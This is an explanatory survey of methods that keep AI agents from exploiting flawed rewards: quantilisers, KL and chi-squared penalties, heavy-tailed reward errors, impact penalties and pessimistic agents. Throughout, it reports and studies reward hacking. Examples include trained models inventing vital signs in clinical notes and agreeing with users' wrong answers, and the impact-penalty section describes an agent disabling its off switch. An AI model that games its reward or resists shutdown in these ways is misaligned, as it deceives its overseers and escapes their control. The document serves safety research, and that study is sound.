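The bound applies to a single choice. Suppose a quantiliser trades shares, and each day it picks from the top-scoring tenth of what a human trader might do. The human makes a certain aggressive trade one day in ten, and the market crashes only if somebody makes that trade six days in a row. If the human decides independently each day, the chance of a crash over any given six days is one in a million. If the aggressive trade always has the highest score, the quantiliser makes it every day and the crash is certain. Each day's choice is at most ten times as likely as it is for the human, but over six days these factors multiply to a million.

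If the harm from each trade were separate and added up, the total would stay within ten times the human's. The bound does not hold when harm depends on a combination of choices. Designers could restore it by having the agent choose a whole six-day plan from the top tenth of human plans. But then the agent would perform only about as well as a human in a good week, because a human almost never makes the best trade six days in a row.

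The base distribution also has to be safe. If people cause harm 1 percent of the time, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could cause it every time without violating the bound. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, because a random action from the whole distribution has to be safe and one from the top 1 percent has to be good enough to solve the task. For hard tasks it may be impossible to meet both requirements. If people would find a working plan only one time in a billion, *q* must be about one in a billion, and the bound then allows a billion times the human level of harm.

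Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks, a mix of control problems and games, with flawed rewards and several hundred to several thousand demonstrations for each. In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forwards earned reward for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers earned more true reward than the ordinary agent on all three tasks. However, they did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. The trained quantilisers were approximations learned from a sample of demonstrations. The theory was also a poor guide to where they would succeed, since its guarantee covered only one task, a pinball game in which they did not do especially well.

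### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a softer restraint. They reward the model for a high proxy reward but subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The model maximises

average proxy reward − β Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the trusted one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

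π₀(*a*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β),

where *R*(*a*) is the answer's proxy reward.

This formula puts no cap on how much more likely an answer can become. Suppose the trusted model gives a sensible answer 99.9 percent of the time and a bad one 0.1 percent of the time, but the proxy scores the bad answer 10 points higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the bad answer by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the trained model gives it about 96 percent of the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would give it at most 10 percent of the time.

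The penalty also does not protect against errors in the proxy reward among answers that are equally likely under the trusted policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that the proxy reward alone then determines which of these answers the new policy is more likely to give.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured how badly this can fail in a setting simple enough to calculate the best policy exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only that answer or the correct one. Before optimisation, it was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. The proxy reward came from the same model, prompted to judge answers and reward agreement with the user. The optimal policy for that proxy with a KL penalty was wrong 37.7 percent of the time.

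The researchers then corrected the judge by replacing its scores with true labels on a sample of answers. When they sampled from the original model, 256 labels left the error rate above 33 percent, because that model rarely produced the wrong answers that the judge overrated. They proposed envelope sampling, which instead draws answers from the policy that training against the uncorrected judge would produce, with extra weight on that policy's rarer outputs. Half of the answers sampled this way were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1 percent, below its starting level.

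Envelope sampling also worked in a more realistic test, in which a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave complete notes high scores, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. After training against a judge corrected with eight ordinary notes, 19.8 percent of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.6 percent before training. When eight envelope samples were used to correct the judge instead, the figure was 1.0 percent. A stronger language model, rather than a physician, supplied the reference judgements. The method patches the judge before training starts, and the results show that restraint alone can leave much of the problem to be fixed by patching.

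The route a policy takes away from the trusted one may matter, as well as the distance. Developers can periodically replace the trusted policy with the current one and continue training. In theory, *k* rounds of this lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty *k* times weaker, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(*R*/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the two procedures reached similar proxy rewards, but replacing the trusted policy gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes only the end point of training, so it cannot explain this difference.

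### Penalising actions or states

The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in each state, but on a long task, small changes in behaviour can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of an agent that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The agent learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy did, and the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

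The paper's alternative is to penalise differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It measures these differences with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = average of (μ/μ₀ − 1),

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend on a given state and action, and the average is over the new policy's own visits. If the new policy spends all its time on half of what the base policy does, and does each of those things twice as often, χ² is 1.

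This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

provided that the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does. Suppose *r* = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the agent had to move further to get the same gain, so that χ² is 1, the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can offer such a guarantee in general. Designers would have to estimate *r*, however, since they cannot observe the true reward.

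The researchers trained agents on flawed proxies in five environments and measured the true reward. The table shows medians over five runs, in each environment's own units. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
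| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. Both kinds of penalty prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks, agents with penalties on action probabilities did only about as well as the base policy. The chatbot column has no figure for training on the true reward because the larger reward model used as the true reward could itself be hacked. It also has no figure for the penalty on visits because a chatbot that gives a single answer has no later states to reach, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. The penalties differ for agents that use tools over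 many steps, so the result is more relevant to current agents than to the chatbots of 2024.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case. Designers without access to the true reward could not pick that strength so reliably, although the penalty on visits worked over a wider range of strengths. The penalty on visits is harder to apply, because the trainers need a second network to estimate how far the agent's visits differ from those of the base policy.

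### When a few errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards with heavy tails, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They proved that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while being no more useful than it.

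For example, suppose the trusted policy's outputs have a proxy reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy copies it, except that a fraction 10/*t* of its outputs score above *t*. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more, whatever *t* is.

| Threshold *t* | Share of extreme outputs | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.01 | about 100 |
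| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.00015 | about 100 |

The KL penalty almost vanishes as the extreme outputs get rarer and their scores higher. If those scores are errors, the agent gains a lot of reward without doing anything useful. Applying the KL penalty to visited states would not help, because the problem is how KL divergence measures distance. The chi-squared divergence stays high because it penalises large increases in probability much more heavily.

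Quantilisers have a milder version of this problem. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random among outputs above some threshold score. If the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually selects for errors alone. The average true value then falls back to that of the base distribution, so the agent does no harm on average but is no better than imitation.

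When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the KL penalty works well, and weakening it can increase the true value without limit. To see which case applies in practice, the researchers sampled tens of thousands of outputs and scored them with two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that would get unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring input in 1 percent of cases would have added only about 0.03 to the average reward, at a large KL divergence of 13.35. This is reassuring about those two models, but their errors probably did not meet the other condition, independence from the true value.

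Limiting the reward also rules out this failure. A coding agent that earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 otherwise cannot find an output worth a million points. It can still cheat on the tests if an exploit scores as well as honest work and is easier to find.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a close relative of chi-squared. It proved that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. The same holds for best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and a judge picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-*n* resembles a quantiliser because it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as before.

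The researchers made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward then became an unreliable predictor of a stronger reward model's scores, but Rényi penalties made the relationship steadier. This was a stress test, since the tails were artificial. Limiting how far a proxy reward can inflate also does not ensure that the true reward increases.

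### Penalising side effects in general

All these methods need a trusted policy to start from. An impact penalty instead compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done less. Amodei and colleagues preferred one general penalty to a list of forbidden side effects, partly because side effects are more alike than tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture, so a penalty tested on one might work on the other. They also thought side effects would be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves.

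Impact is hard to define. Measuring how much the world has changed depends on how the agent represents it, so a spinning fan could count as a constant object or as endless change. Amodei and colleagues considered measuring the agent's influence instead, using empowerment, which is how precisely an agent can control its future. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

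Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018, measures what the agent has made harder to achieve. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be γⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps it takes to get from state *x* to state *y* and γ is a discount factor. If *y* is out of reach, *R* is 0. The penalty is the average, over all states *y*, of

max(*R*(baseline; *y*) − *R*(current; *y*), 0),

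where the baseline is the state used for comparison.

Suppose a room has a door that is open or closed and a vase that is whole or broken, which makes four states. Opening the door, closing it and breaking the vase each take one step, and nobody can repair the vase. The baseline is an open door and a whole vase, and γ is 0.9. If the agent closes the door, two states become slightly harder to reach, and the penalty is (0.1 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.05. If it breaks the vase, the two states with a whole vase become unreachable, and the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4, or about 0.48, even though nobody has told the agent that vases matter.

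Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, avoids comparing every state. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is the average, over the auxiliary goals *i*, of

|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is the reward the agent could collect if it pursued goal *i* from then on. The agent never actually pursues these goals.

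This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off, so it can earn only 1 point on each of three auxiliary goals if it does nothing. If it disables the switch, it could earn 10, 4 and 6. The penalty for disabling the switch is (9 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 5.7. Relative reachability would give no penalty, because disabling the switch makes no state unreachable.

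Tests in small gridworlds supported this. Both penalties led agents to avoid irreversible damage, such as pushing a box into a corner, but only attainable utility preservation kept the agent from disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues later tried their method in SafeLife, a much larger game with complex patterns that an agent can easily destroy. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects. These results show that a general penalty can prevent damage nobody has listed, at least in simple simulated worlds.

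### What to compare the world with

Any impact penalty needs a baseline, and each of the usual choices can cause misbehaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent resists changes that it did not cause, including other people's actions |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the good effects of its own work |
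| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent has no reason to clean up after its earlier actions |

Undoing good effects is known as offsetting. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that has to build a house for someone while having little impact. Living in the house would change the person's life for years, so the agent might build it and then keep the person out. Like an agent that finds the nearest unblocked strategy, it reduces its measured impact in a way its designers did not intend. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting whatever follows from achieving the goal, such as the person moving in. But some of these effects are unwanted, such as the house later collapsing, so they would also have the agent ask about the goal's consequences.

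Comparing each action with doing nothing from now on removes the reason for offsetting, because past benefits are already part of the baseline. This also removes the reason for useful offsetting. For example, an agent that has opened a door and let the rain in receives no further penalty for leaving it open.

Doing nothing is not always harmless either. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely just stop. They suggest using a policy known to be safe as the baseline, but designers then need a trusted policy again. An impact penalty also gives the agent no reason to prevent harm that would have happened anyway. Designers must set the strength of the penalty carefully, because the agent will do nothing if it is too strong and will accept damage in exchange for reward if it is too weak.

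### Familiar and approved options

An agent can also go wrong by finding an odd case that technically satisfies its goal. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to recognise screwdrivers from examples of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make one. The cheapest object it classifies as a screwdriver might be extremely small. The training examples did not rule this out, because the other objects included no tiny, useless screwdrivers.

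They propose teaching the system a conservative concept, which excludes highly unusual examples. The concept must not be so narrow that the system accepts only exact copies of the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen, because it could then fail just because it lacked the right shade of paint. One option is to accept only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers given the training data. Another is to identify the features that matter, match the examples on those, and use a separate detector to reject anything anomalous. They warn that the method for identifying features may create odd cases of its own, though the detector could perhaps catch some of them. It is also still unclear what counts as a reasonably conservative concept.

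Pessimistic agents apply similar caution to whole plans. In Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's 2020 design, the agent considers many models of how the world works and produces reward. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 99 percent, then judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. If even the best plan looks worse than what a human mentor might achieve, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

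Suppose a medical agent can recommend a standard dose, worth 6 points in all of its models, or a new dose. The agent gives 96 percent probability to models in which the new dose is worth 10 points, and 4 percent to one in which it is worth −50. The new dose is worth 7.6 points on average, so an ordinary agent recommends it. The pessimistic agent judges the new dose by the −50 and recommends the standard dose.

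Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while asking for help less and less often. With enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a certain kind of unprecedented event before the mentor does. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is correct, and the agent considers far too many models to compute in practice. The cautious planner in inverse reward design works on the same principle and also needs the true reward function to be among its candidates.

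### What caution costs

None of these restraints distinguishes beneficial new actions from harmful ones, so they limit both. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution of human behaviour. If people would think of a particular cure one time in a million, the quantiliser proposes it at most one time in ten thousand. An impact penalty would also count against the cure because curing a disease has a large effect on the world, and a pessimistic agent would treat an untested drug as a risk.

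The experiments in *Correlated Proxies* give some idea of how much performance these limits sacrifice. The agent with a chi-squared penalty on its visits achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, and 84 percent in the traffic task. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 percent, and none of the other penalties did better than about 21 percent. The agent there avoided reward hacking mainly by staying close to a base policy that was far from the best one.

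This may be acceptable when ordinary competence is enough. A customer-service agent that answers tickets about as well as a good employee is still useful, and it has little need for strategies no employee would try. It is much less acceptable in research, where developers want an agent to find ideas that people have not had. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer can get a more capable product by choosing a smaller *q* or a weaker penalty, and the resulting harm may not show up until later.

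Designers can recover some of the lost performance by having people examine unfamiliar options instead of excluding them all. Envelope sampling does this for language models by directing experts to the rare outputs that training would otherwise favour. It works only if the experts can tell a good unfamiliar output from a bad one. They can check whether a transcript includes a patient's blood pressure, but they may be unable to judge a plan that is better than anything they would have thought of. MONA also loses performance on plans of this kind.
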